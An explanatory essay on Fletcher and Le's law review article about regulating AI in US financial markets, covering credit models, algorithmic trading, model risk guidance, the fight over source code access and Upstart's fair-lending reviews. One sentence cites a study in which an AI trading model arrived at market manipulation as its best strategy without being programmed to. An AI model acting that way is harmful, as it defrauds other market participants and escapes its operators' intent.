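# Fletcher and Le on Holding AI Accountable in Financial Markets

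## The article and the uses of AI it examines

Gina-Gail S. Fletcher and Michelle M. Le argue in a 2022 law review article, *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, that US financial regulators cannot hold AI accountable with their existing tools. They want regulators to make particular people responsible for each system, check the data it depends on, and have access to its source code. They also want government to leave as little of this work as possible to the industry.

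When the article came out in May 2022, Fletcher was a law professor at Duke University, and Le, who had a law degree from Duke, was an associate at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. According to Duke University's *Gina-Gail Fletcher*, Fletcher's fields are financial regulation and market manipulation. A year earlier, Fletcher had published an article on deterring manipulation by algorithms. The 2022 article appeared in a symposium issue of the Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment and Technology Law (volume 24, pages 289 to 322). Fletcher and Le call it a "preliminary exploration" with the modest goal of considering what future rules should contain and identifying self-regulation as one ingredient that lawmakers should use sparingly. It reports no experiments or new data. To describe how algorithms behave in markets, Fletcher and Le rely mostly on earlier legal scholarship, especially William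 Magnuson's *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, and on speeches that Lael Brainard gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

Fletcher and Le define "AI accountability" narrowly in two footnotes. The law does not recognize AI as a person, so nobody can hold it accountable any more than they could a telephone. The people and firms that develop or deploy a system must therefore answer for what it does. Fletcher and Le ask only what a regulator can do to make them answer. They set aside lawsuits by private parties, which they say deserve their own study. The article therefore covers an agency that examines or fines a lender, but not a rejected borrower who sues one.

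Most of the systems Fletcher and Le discuss use machine learning. A lender could write a rule by hand, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed a set share of income. With machine learning, developers give a program the records of past loans and a goal, such as predicting default. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the records, and the lender then applies it to new applicants. The developers choose the goal and the data, but they do not write the rule and often cannot say what it is. Fletcher and Le also use "AI" loosely to include older trading programs that follow preset instructions, but the term has no sharp boundary in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some decades-old regression techniques could arguably count as AI.

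### Credit, trading and risk management

Lenders have traditionally judged applicants on their credit score, debts, income and credit history. Some now also give a model "alternative data", which can include education, rent payments, how often the applicant has moved, online shopping and social media activity. This benefits people whom the older method turns away because they have little or no credit record. Many of them belong to minorities. One AI provider told GAO that credit unions using its model had reported a 40 percent rise in approvals for women and people of color. The provider sells the model, however, and the figure doesn't show how many of the loans were repaid.

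The same data can lead to discrimination. A model with no field for race may still use a neutral-looking fact that predicts default partly because it correlates with race, which lawyers call proxy discrimination. If the records come from a period of biased lending, the model will reproduce the bias. Fletcher and Le add that such outcomes may go unnoticed. US law protects borrowers largely by giving them a right to know why a lender refused them, but when a model weighs many facts at once, there may be no single reason. Fletcher and Le also object to the data collection, since it is unsettled how much of a person's browsing history a lender should be able to gather and use.

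In trading, firms use algorithms to choose investments and to place orders far faster than people can. Fletcher and Le credit this with lower costs, prices that respond quickly to news, and better liquidity, which means buyers and sellers can more easily find someone to trade with. They worry about abnormal conditions. The developer has to guess which situations the program will face, and a program built on data from one kind of market may fail in another, at a speed that leaves people little time to step in. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when software-driven selling took nearly a thousand points off the US stock market before it recovered, all in roughly an hour.

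They also describe two routes to herding. Algorithms of similar design that read similar information may reach the same conclusion, or algorithms of different design may use one another's output as input without any check that it is sound. Opinions differ on how likely either is. GAO reports that some market participants expect models and data to be varied enough to prevent herding, while a small number of shared suppliers would make it more likely. GAO also cites a study in which an AI model arrived at market manipulation as its best investment strategy without being programmed to do so.

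Fletcher and Le write that algorithms have at times accounted for at least 60 percent of all trades, citing The Robust Trader, a website for traders, which is thin support for a claim about whole markets. A more recent figure comes from a broker. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor 2025) puts high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) at close to 45 percent of US share volume. That figure is compatible with 60 percent because it leaves out other algorithmic trading, such as a pension fund's broker using an algorithm to split up a large order. For futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, the evidence is official but older. The CFTC (2019), the federal derivatives regulator, studied orders in 30 contracts between 2013 and 2018, and Gizmodo reported from that study that livestock was the only market where automation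 accounted for less than 70 percent of trades. So 60 percent is a believable figure for automated trading, and probably a low one for most futures. None of these figures measures how much trading involves machine learning, which is the article's main subject.

In the remaining use, which is less visible to the public, banks run models over their transactions and loans to estimate how much they could lose and how much cash they may suddenly need. According to GAO, AI can track thousands of risk factors daily and test a portfolio against thousands of economic scenarios. Regulators draw on the banks' estimates when they decide how closely to supervise them. They also require banks to hold capital as a cushion against losses, and they require more of the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. A model that misjudges risk can therefore mislead both the bank and its supervisor, and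 trouble at one large bank can spread to others. Fletcher and Le quote Brainard's warning about models that make "grossly inaccurate predictions" when real inputs differ subtly from the training data.

The article appeared six months before ChatGPT, but its choice of uses has held up reasonably well. GAO found in 2025 that most AI in finance was still machine learning that predicts or sorts, and that firms mainly used generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, to help their own staff. AI agents that act for customers are newer. In May 2026, participants at a U.S. Treasury roundtable asked regulators to start a conversation about liability, particularly where agents buy and sell (U.S. Treasury 2026). The next month, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission about agents that trade for retail investors and raised "the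 accountability of AI developers" (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

### Who regulates what

Several agencies regulate finance in the United States. The table below follows the lists from GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). It adds the Federal Trade Commission, which Fletcher and Le include because it acts against companies whose algorithms harm consumers.

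| Regulator | Whom or what it oversees | Where it meets the three uses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies; state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | Banks' risk models and lending |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks and federal savings associations | Banks' risk models and lending |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System; also insures deposits | Banks' risk models and lending |
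| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stock exchanges, brokers, investment funds, many investment advisers | Trading and investment advice |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures exchanges, swap dealers and other derivatives intermediaries | Trading in derivatives |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Its member brokers; a private body under SEC oversight | Trading by brokers |
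| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer financial products, at banks with over $10 billion in assets and at certain other lenders | Credit decisions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Companies generally, for deceptive, unfair or anticompetitive conduct | Credit decisions and the use of personal data |

A firm's legal form usually determines which agency supervises it. The Congressional Research Service points out that two kinds of firm can do much the same thing under different rules, so a national bank and an online lender using identical credit models may have different supervisors. Fletcher and Le worry about regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest.

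Supervision also has gaps. GAO found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, has no authority to examine the technology companies that supply them with AI. Fletcher and Le seem to overstate how widely registration applies in derivatives markets. They write that everyone who trades futures and derivatives must register with the CFTC or seek an exemption, but the Congressional Research Service lists exchanges, dealers, advisers and other intermediaries, not traders as such. A firm that trades futures only with its own money may therefore never register. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) recommends that regulators require financial firms other than banks to identify themselves and disclose relevant information about their AI, which would narrow gaps of this kind.

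### Before the harm and after it

Regulators can act ex ante, before anything has gone wrong, through capital requirements, registration and routine examinations, or ex post, through fines, orders and prosecutions. The two overlap, since the prospect of a fine also deters misconduct. In 2023 the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers on their use of AI without waiting for clients to lose money, and its officials told GAO that most of the advisers lacked comprehensive policies for it. The CFPB acted ex post in 2022 against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. That action is also a clear example of accountability in Fletcher and Le's sense, because the bank answered for what its software did.

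Opaque models make both kinds of control harder. A supervisor who cannot follow how a model decides will struggle to foresee its failures, and a prosecutor may have no human intention to prove afterwards. Officials at most of the agencies nonetheless told GAO that their existing legal powers were generally sufficient for now. They are judging their own work, but the OCC has sent banks 17 formal notices of AI-related problems to fix since fiscal year 2020. That record is hard to reconcile with Fletcher and Le's broadest claim, that outdated guidance leaves AI effectively unregulated as far as the safety of banks is concerned. Their more careful claim is that the powers exist but fit AI poorly, and the number of notices does not show whether that is true.

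Fletcher and Le trace the dangers to two problems. People cannot see how a model reaches its output (the black box problem), and the model is only as good as its data (data dependence). They then test three existing approaches against those problems. Prudential regulation, which keeps banks safe and sound, relies on guidance about models that regulators wrote in 2011, before banks took up newer techniques. Registration and supervision of traders rest largely on broad principles, which can be so vague that they regulate nothing. Enforcement is flexible, but it comes late, and it can punish small firms for failing to keep up with complicated rules or deter cautious firms from adopting new technology. From these weaknesses Fletcher and Le derive four elements for future rules: humans who bear responsibility for a system, regulation of data backed by access to source code, a small role for self-regulation,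 and enough flexibility to cope with techniques that do not yet exist. The fourth is the least developed, with barely a page on newer kinds of neural network and on people who feed a system false inputs to fool it.

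## Seeing how a model reaches its decisions

Programmers choose a credit model's goal and data, and training determines how the model uses that data. In a neural network, one common kind of model, the program starts with random numbers and adjusts them slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce its errors on past loans. No programmer specifies that a recent change of address should count against an applicant, or by how much. If the finished model does count it, the effect may be spread across thousands of numbers that also handle income, debts and everything else. The programmers can print all those numbers and still be unable to state the rule. This is the black box problem, and Fletcher and Le stress that the process is opaque "even to the algorithm's coders".

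A developer can restrict a model that learns from data to a form that people can read, such as a table in which each fact about an applicant adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Such a model is interpretable by design, because the calculation is the explanation. With an opaque model, the lender has to work out an explanation afterwards from the model's behavior. The lender can change one fact about an applicant at a time and see how the score changes, or build a simple model that imitates the opaque one for similar applicants. Either method describes how the model behaves for cases close to that applicant's, and the description can be wrong for other cases.

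Fletcher and Le report that Federal Reserve governor Brainard suggested in 2021 that the central bank might accept both interpretable and opaque models. Regulators would review the interpretable ones, and the opaque ones would have to undergo tests that yield explanations after the fact. Requiring interpretable models everywhere would be simpler, but Hammer (2024) warns in *Navigating the Neural Network* that there may be a tradeoff between explainability and performance. In lending, a less accurate model can turn away more people who would have repaid.

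### Giving reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons in an adverse action notice. These reasons can help an applicant correct a mistake in their file or notice possible discrimination. Fletcher and Le doubt that lenders can always comply when they use complex models. They also mention that the lending company Upstart, whose models use 1,500 variables, generates its notices automatically. Software can therefore produce a notice even for a very complicated model, but it is harder to establish that the notice gives the right reasons.

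An invented example shows why. A model gives an applicant with a clean file a score of 0.70, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.60. Factor A, perhaps a recent move, lowers the score by 0.05, and so does factor B, perhaps a new job. An applicant with both loses a further 0.08, because past borrowers who had just moved and just changed jobs defaulted unusually often.

| Applicant's file | Score | Decision |
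|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.70 | Approve |
| A only | 0.65 | Approve |
| B only | 0.65 | Approve |
| Both A and B | 0.52 | Refuse |

The lender refused the applicant with both A and B, though neither would have led to a refusal on its own. Removing either one raises the score to 0.65 and reverses the refusal, so each looks like the reason.

A's share of the loss is also unclear. Removing A first raises the score from 0.52 to 0.65, a gain of 0.13. Removing A after B raises it only from 0.65 to 0.70, a gain of 0.05. The average over the two orders is 0.09. B's average is the same, so together they account for the whole 0.18 that the applicant lost. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and some widely used explanation tools are based on it.

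The choice of method matters when a lender has to rank its reasons. Suppose the applicant also has a factor C, which always counts 0.07 against them. C is the worst of the three if the lender measures how much each factor would count against someone with an otherwise clean file, since A or B would count only 0.05. But A and B are worse, at 0.13 each, if the lender measures how much this applicant would gain if one factor disappeared. A lender that names one main reason could therefore defend choosing C or choosing one of the other two.

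Nothing in this model is secret, so publishing it would not resolve the problem. Opaque models are even harder to explain. With 1,500 variables, no tool can try every order of removal, so it has to estimate the average from a sample of orders. Someone also has to choose a substitute value for each variable the tool removes.

The month after the article appeared, the CFPB published a circular on this problem, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, including a related circular on sample forms for such notices. The duty to give reasons comes from an act of Congress, which the agency cannot withdraw, so lenders gained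 no exemption for complex models. But applicants lost an official statement that complexity is no excuse, which they or a state official could have quoted to a lender.

### What bank examiners can check

A bank examiner mostly wants to know whether a model is sound overall, and less often why it scored one person as it did. Fletcher and Le say the examiner can find out by reading the source code or by running the model and testing its behavior. They see some use in disclosing the code, since it allows targeted tests with particular inputs. But they quote Magnuson's description of source code as "notoriously complex and inscrutable", and accept that even simple mistakes can be hard to find in it. Reading the code also doesn't show how a model will behave in a changing market.

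US bank regulators relied mainly on testing. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that banks should subject their models to serious criticism. According to Fletcher and Le, this included testing the theory and logic behind a model's design, validating the model and its data, and checking its performance over a range of inputs. Banks also needed policies for developing and using models. The Federal Reserve had similar expectations for AI tools that banks bought from outside.

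Fletcher and Le argue that AI in banks is effectively unregulated because models have become so much more complex since 2011 that much of this guidance is "obsolete and inapplicable". They offer little support for this. Their footnote refers readers back to their own account of how markets use AI, and they do not show which parts of the guidance fail. The part about testing the theory behind a model plausibly does fail, because the developers of a learned model may have no theory beyond the fact that it fitted the records. But an expert can still check the data and measure performance without understanding the model's internal workings.

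On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly replaced the guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve). The agencies cite "significant advancements in modeling practices" among their reasons, which partly supports Fletcher and Le's complaint about the old guidance's age. They kept effective challenge, though, and they apply the new text to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own). They also address the weak point by saying that, for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The agencies were revising their own work and had reason to think well of it, but they evidently believe that the 2011 approach can handle ordinary machine learning.

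Under the new guidance, banks compare a model's predictions with what later happened and keep monitoring the model as markets and customers change. Scrutiny should be stricter for models that affect more money or serve a more important purpose. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

They also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So if an examiner finds that a bank never validated an important model, citing the guidance is not enough, and the examiner has to argue that the omission was unsafe or unlawful. The OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook on the same day, according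 to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agentic AI. Fletcher and Le's criticism that the rules had a gap applied better to generative and agentic AI in April 2026 than it had to machine learning in 2022. The agencies said that they planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

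In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners to use in supervising AI in banks' ordinary business. Following an executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, not just for machines that surpass people. The framework, which the OCC (2026) prepared with the help of AI, is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ties the strength of a bank's controls more to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-following program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

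Under this approach, an examiner can demand stronger safeguards for a dangerous use without first understanding the model. Explainability is still among the factors a bank could weigh when it classifies a use of AI by risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also notes that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but doesn't change the bank's legal duties. The OCC's framework itself creates no enforceable standards.

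By mid-2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in every routine examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts to contain the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, accepts that the recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that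 examiners have tools they can already use. Banks' use of AI is therefore subject to routine oversight, but examiners have few specific standards that they can enforce.

### The fight over trading firms' source code

Fletcher and Le also want regulators to have the source code. They call access to it "necessary" for supervising AI, though insufficient by itself, and say that checking the data without it is an "empty exercise". Their main precedent is a failed proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, a set of rules for firms that trade futures by algorithm, which the CFTC unanimously proposed in December 2015. The rules would have required firms that traded only with their own money to register, and would have let the agency obtain their source code without a subpoena.

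The rules would also have required firms to keep an orderly record of their code. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) describes a repository with a copy of all code in live use and a log showing who made each material change, when, and why. The proposal also called for safety checks on orders by the trading firm, the broker that handles its orders, and the exchange.

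The industry objected to nearly all of it. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency received 54 comment letters, held a public roundtable in June 2016 and received 19 more letters, every one of which expressed concern. In November 2016 it published a revised version with two levels of checks and altered provisions on source code. Commenters still found the rules too prescriptive and expensive. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both versions and specifically rejected compulsory access to source code without a subpoena.

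Fletcher and Le suggest that the proposal failed because of its source code provision, which was certainly a large part of the trouble. The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, singled it out as the most problematic element, and another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, thought it was probably unconstitutional. No court decided that question, since the rule never took effect. But the commission also rejected the registration of more firms and the detailed list of controls, so removing the source code provision might not have saved the rest. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, agreed that parts of the proposal may have gone too far but still saw value in its risk controls. The CFTC can still seek source code by subpoena, and the dispute was over whether it should be able to see a program on request, without one.

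The CFTC proposed three "risk principles" in place of the withdrawn rules and adopted them in December 2020. They apply to exchanges and cover all electronic trading, whether a person or a program places the order. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions, put every electronic order through pre-trade risk controls such as a maximum order size, and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are "reasonably designed" for the purpose.

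The commissioners' statements give good support to Fletcher and Le's complaint that principles alone can end up regulating nothing. Quintenz, who favored the principles, said that they merely codified what exchanges already did. Rostin Behnam, who voted against them, agreed and pointed out that they were three sentences long, while the withdrawn rules had filled more than six pages. Behnam also had the opposite worry, that terms this vague could let the CFTC punish an exchange after an accident for failing to do something nobody had told it to do.

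Tarbert's defense was that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have stayed fixed while trading kept changing, and that exchanges understand their own risks better than the agency does. An episode from 2019 lends some support to each side. Message traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange dealt with the problem itself by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders, but only after the surge. Behnam believed compulsory limits on messages could have prevented the surge.

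These principles and the withdrawn limits on orders can be applied without knowing how a trading program reaches its decisions. A maximum order size stops a mistakenly large order whatever caused it, which is useful when the program is opaque. But it doesn't stop a program from manipulating prices through many small orders.

### What the code would show

Trading firms' most obvious objection is secrecy. A strategy loses its value once competitors know it, and each copy of the code that leaves the firm makes a leak more likely. Fletcher and Le are too dismissive in calling the industry's resistance a "knee-jerk reaction", but the objection mostly concerns how regulators should handle code. An examiner could read it on the firm's premises, for instance. At least one AI company, Upstart, agreed to give the CFPB its source code.

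The other difficulties come from the article itself. Fletcher and Le first describe source code as hard to read and a poor guide to a model's behavior, but later make access to it a requirement. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator may need something that is hard to use, but Fletcher and Le never explain how an examiner working with the code would overcome these problems. Fletcher (2025) returns to AI regulation in financial markets in *The Limits of Transparency*, a chapter accepted for a Cambridge University Press handbook. The chapter's title suggests continuing doubts about transparency.

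Machine learning poses a more basic problem, because a learned model's source code mainly contains the instructions for learning rather than the rules for its decisions. In a conventional trading program, programmers write the rule for buying and selling into the code, where a reader can find it, and a log of changes can help to trace an error. Behnam mentioned the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error. Source code is most useful for that kind of failure. With machine learning, two lenders could run identical code on different loan records and end up with models that treat the same applicant differently. The code would not reveal the difference, which would be in the learned values.

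The code of a learned model is still useful because it shows what goal the developers set, which facts they fed in, how they filled gaps in the records and how the lender turns a score into a decision. An examiner could discover from it, for example, that a lender discards incomplete applications before they reach the model. The phrase "empty exercise" overstates the case. An examiner who can submit invented applicants to a model and compare the scores can learn a good deal about how it uses data without reading any code. Because the code alone isn't enough to reproduce any decision, an examiner would do best with a working copy of the model, including its learned values, together with the training data and the code.

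Banks often do not have all of this themselves. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may treat its code, data or methods as proprietary and withhold them from the bank. They still expect the bank to understand the vendor's model and test whether it works. A right to demand source code from banks would therefore not cover many of the models they use unless it also applied to vendors.

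## Checking the data a model learns from

What a model learns depends on its data as well as its source code, so an examiner also needs to know which records it was trained on. Fletcher and Le therefore argue that regulating AI in finance must include regulating data. They take most of their account of what can go wrong from Magnuson's *Artificial Financial Intelligence* (2020). Magnuson, a law professor at Texas A&M University, reaches the milder conclusion that existing financial law already covers the relevant conduct and regulators mainly need better information.

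### What can go wrong with data

Proxy discrimination is hard to fix by deleting data. If loan officers once refused most applicants from a mainly Black neighborhood, a model trained on their decisions can use the ZIP code as a proxy for race and keep refusing applicants from that neighborhood. Removing the ZIP code may not help much if other data, such as a name or a college, also indicate race. Training the model on repayments instead of past decisions helps only partly, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

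A model also learns little about anything that seldom appears in its records. Magnuson cites a study in which facial recognition programs misclassified 1 percent of light-skinned men but more than a third of dark-skinned women. A credit model can make the same kind of mistake about a small group of borrowers with unusual finances. In risk management, the missing cases are often disasters. A bank that trains a model on ten calm years gives it no examples of the losses that are most important to predict.

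Accurate and complete data can still mislead a model because markets change, which statisticians call non-stationarity. Magnuson imagines a model trained on data from 1995 to 2000. It would have learned that technology start-ups beat other investments, and might well have recommended Pets.com, which raised $82 million in 2000 and went bankrupt nine months later. Patterns can also vanish because people discover them. If traders learn that a share always rises in spring, they buy it in winter, and the spring rise disappears. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, but if those records come from the same years, the test cannot show that the years were unusual. Later records make a better test, though only for changes that have already happened.

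More data usually makes for a better model, which gives firms a reason to collect as much as they can. Magnuson suggests that people's Facebook friends or their movements might help predict whether they repay loans. Such collection threatens privacy and favors large firms that already hold the most data. Accuracy checks don't limit this collection, since intrusive data can be accurate. Fletcher and Le describe all these problems but don't say which checks would address each one.

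### How models can herd

Herding can do damage even if each firm's data is sound. In a hypothetical market, ten firms hold the same stock, and each firm's sales lower the price by 0.5 percent of its starting value. Bad news then lowers the price by 2 percent.

| When the firms sell | What happens | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All ten after a fall of 2 percent | They sell together and take off another 5 points | 7 percent |
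| One at 2 percent, one at 3, and so on up to 11 | One firm sells, and the price never falls by 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| One at 2 percent, one at 2.5, and so on up to 6.5 | Each firm's sales set off the next firm's | 7 percent |

Using different programs protects this market only if the gaps between their selling triggers are larger than the price drop caused by one firm's sale. If the triggers are half a point apart, ten different programs do as much damage as ten copies of the same program.

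The programs in that chain of sales herd because they react to one another, not because they are alike. Magnuson describes a slower version of this in lending. One lender's model wrongly rejects a borrower, the rejection enters the data that other lenders use, and their models reject the borrower too.

The Flash Crash of 2010, which many observers blamed on high-frequency traders, is only one crash and so is little evidence of how often models that learn from data will herd. Magnuson calls the overall outcome of interactions between such models uncertain. A supervisor who examines one firm's data would not see the danger of herding, because selling after a 2 percent fall may be sensible for each firm alone. The supervisor would have to compare programs across firms, which Fletcher and Le do not propose.

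### Upstart and its no-action letters

Fletcher and Le's main example of data regulation is an arrangement between the CFPB and Upstart, the lending company whose model has 1,500 variables. Banks used Upstart's online platform to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the CFPB (2022). Upstart's model uses alternative data, including applicants' education. According to Mondaq's *CFPB issues no-action letter to lending platform's AI-driven underwriting model*, Upstart was unsure how much analysis it needed to confirm that such variables had no unjustified effect on protected groups. It therefore asked for a no-action letter, in which a regulator says it does not intend to act against a named firm over a described practice.

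Upstart received the CFPB's first such letter in September 2017. The company had to notify the agency before considering new variables, and according to LexBlog, the letter did not bind other regulators or private litigants. In an early comparison described in the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, and its average interest rates were 16 percent lower.

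In November 2020, the CFPB issued Upstart a new no-action letter, meant to last 36 months, during which it would not accuse the company of credit discrimination over the model. In return, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to report significant changes before making them and supply technical documentation. It also had to test the model for adverse impact (worse results for a protected group), check its accuracy for each group, and look for less discriminatory versions.

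On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to cut the letter's term to 18 months, which amounted to ending it at once. The CFPB did so on June 8, weeks after Fletcher and Le's article appeared. Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during "a period of significant economic change" and also mentioned changing priorities at the agency.

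Upstart's reason deserves some weight. When the economy changes, old repayment records predict repayment less well, and a lender that has to wait for permission to update its model may make bad loans in the meantime. Non-stationarity therefore increases the need for data checks, but also the harm done when they are slow. The CFPB accepted that its review would prevent quick business decisions. But the letter ended only eight weeks after Upstart's notice, so nobody learned how long a full review would have taken.

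According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), the CFPB stated in the termination order that it had not done the analysis needed to conclude whether Upstart's model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This is more awkward for Fletcher and Le, because the agency had by then dealt with Upstart under the two letters for nearly five years and had a right to documentation, test results and, on their account, source code. The agency said that more rigorous monitoring would take more time and resources, and a regulator without enough staff to analyze a model gains little from a right to see more of it.

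The arrangement was also voluntary. When Upstart left, it gave up its protection and was still subject to the law, but the CFPB lost its right to advance notice and regular test results. Mandatory duties, with a deadline for the regulator's review, would have addressed the exit and the delay, but not the shortage of resources.

### What Upstart's independent monitor found

Upstart had meanwhile agreed to a separate review. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could penalize people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm recounts this history in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship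 of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Before the testing began, Upstart changed how it used education data. It stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges it classed as minority-serving had the same average as the rest.

Upstart had no record of applicants' race, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, used estimates based on surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50 percent chance of being Black counted as half a Black applicant. The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and investigated any ratio below 0.90. For example, if a lender approved 50 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.88.

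Only Black applicants fell below the threshold, in data from three quarters of 2021 and 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratios. Differences in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits. The monitor stressed that such a disparity in approvals is not unusual among credit models and does not by itself prove a violation. Upstart called it an industry-wide challenge "driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

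The monitor also examined the variables one at a time and found none that appeared to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But a learned model combines variables, and the monitor could not test the combinations. Two facts that each reveal little about an applicant's race may reveal much more together. Anyone who checks a model by inspecting its inputs faces this problem. The comparison of approval rates showed a disparity that was not apparent from the list of variables.

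The next step was to look for a model that would narrow the gap and still serve Upstart's business. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidates and compares them with the existing model using Upstart's confidential measure of error.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
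| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7 percent more | 10.5 percent more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6 percent less | 12.2 percent less |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |

The monitor estimated that the existing model's error score could easily vary by 10 points either way depending on the test loans. It therefore treated a smaller drop in performance as acceptable, and would probably have recommended Model 2. A separate experiment with simpler models gave this some support. The less discriminatory model did 8.9 points worse on loans from the training years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was cautious about this result because that model was built using some information from the later loans.

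Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the recommendation came too late, like the CFPB's review. By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but still rejected the allowance for uncertainty. It argued that two models should be compared directly on the same data, and that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible.

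Upstart has a point about the statistics. One runner can win every race by five seconds even if both runners' times vary by ten seconds from day to day. But even a consistent difference can be too small to matter. Whether a 3.6 percent fall in expected profit matters is a question of law and policy. The estimate also assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct. The monitor warned that lenders will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one exactly.

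Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that the focus on equal outcomes, such as approval rates, neglects differences in how accurately a model predicts creditworthiness and has stifled useful innovation. A lender could approve two groups at the same rate and still choose the wrong people from one of them. This is a good reason to test accuracy, as Upstart's 2020 letter required, while continuing to compare outcomes.

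### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The monitor's search for a fairer model rested on disparate impact, a legal doctrine that the CFPB has since removed from its rules. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it had a worse effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended this. A lender could defend the practice on the ground that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized the doctrine since 1977.

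The CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026, stating that the Act contains no such test, and the rule took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if someone designed or applied them to intentionally help or harm a protected group.

The new rule takes away the main federal reason to test outcomes for personal and car loans. Under the old rule, a low approval ratio gave a careful lender a legal reason to look for a better model. Now it is at most a clue that somebody chose a proxy on purpose, and nobody did if a program found the proxy by itself. Some lenders may even prefer not to test, because the results could show that they knew about a proxy and kept it.

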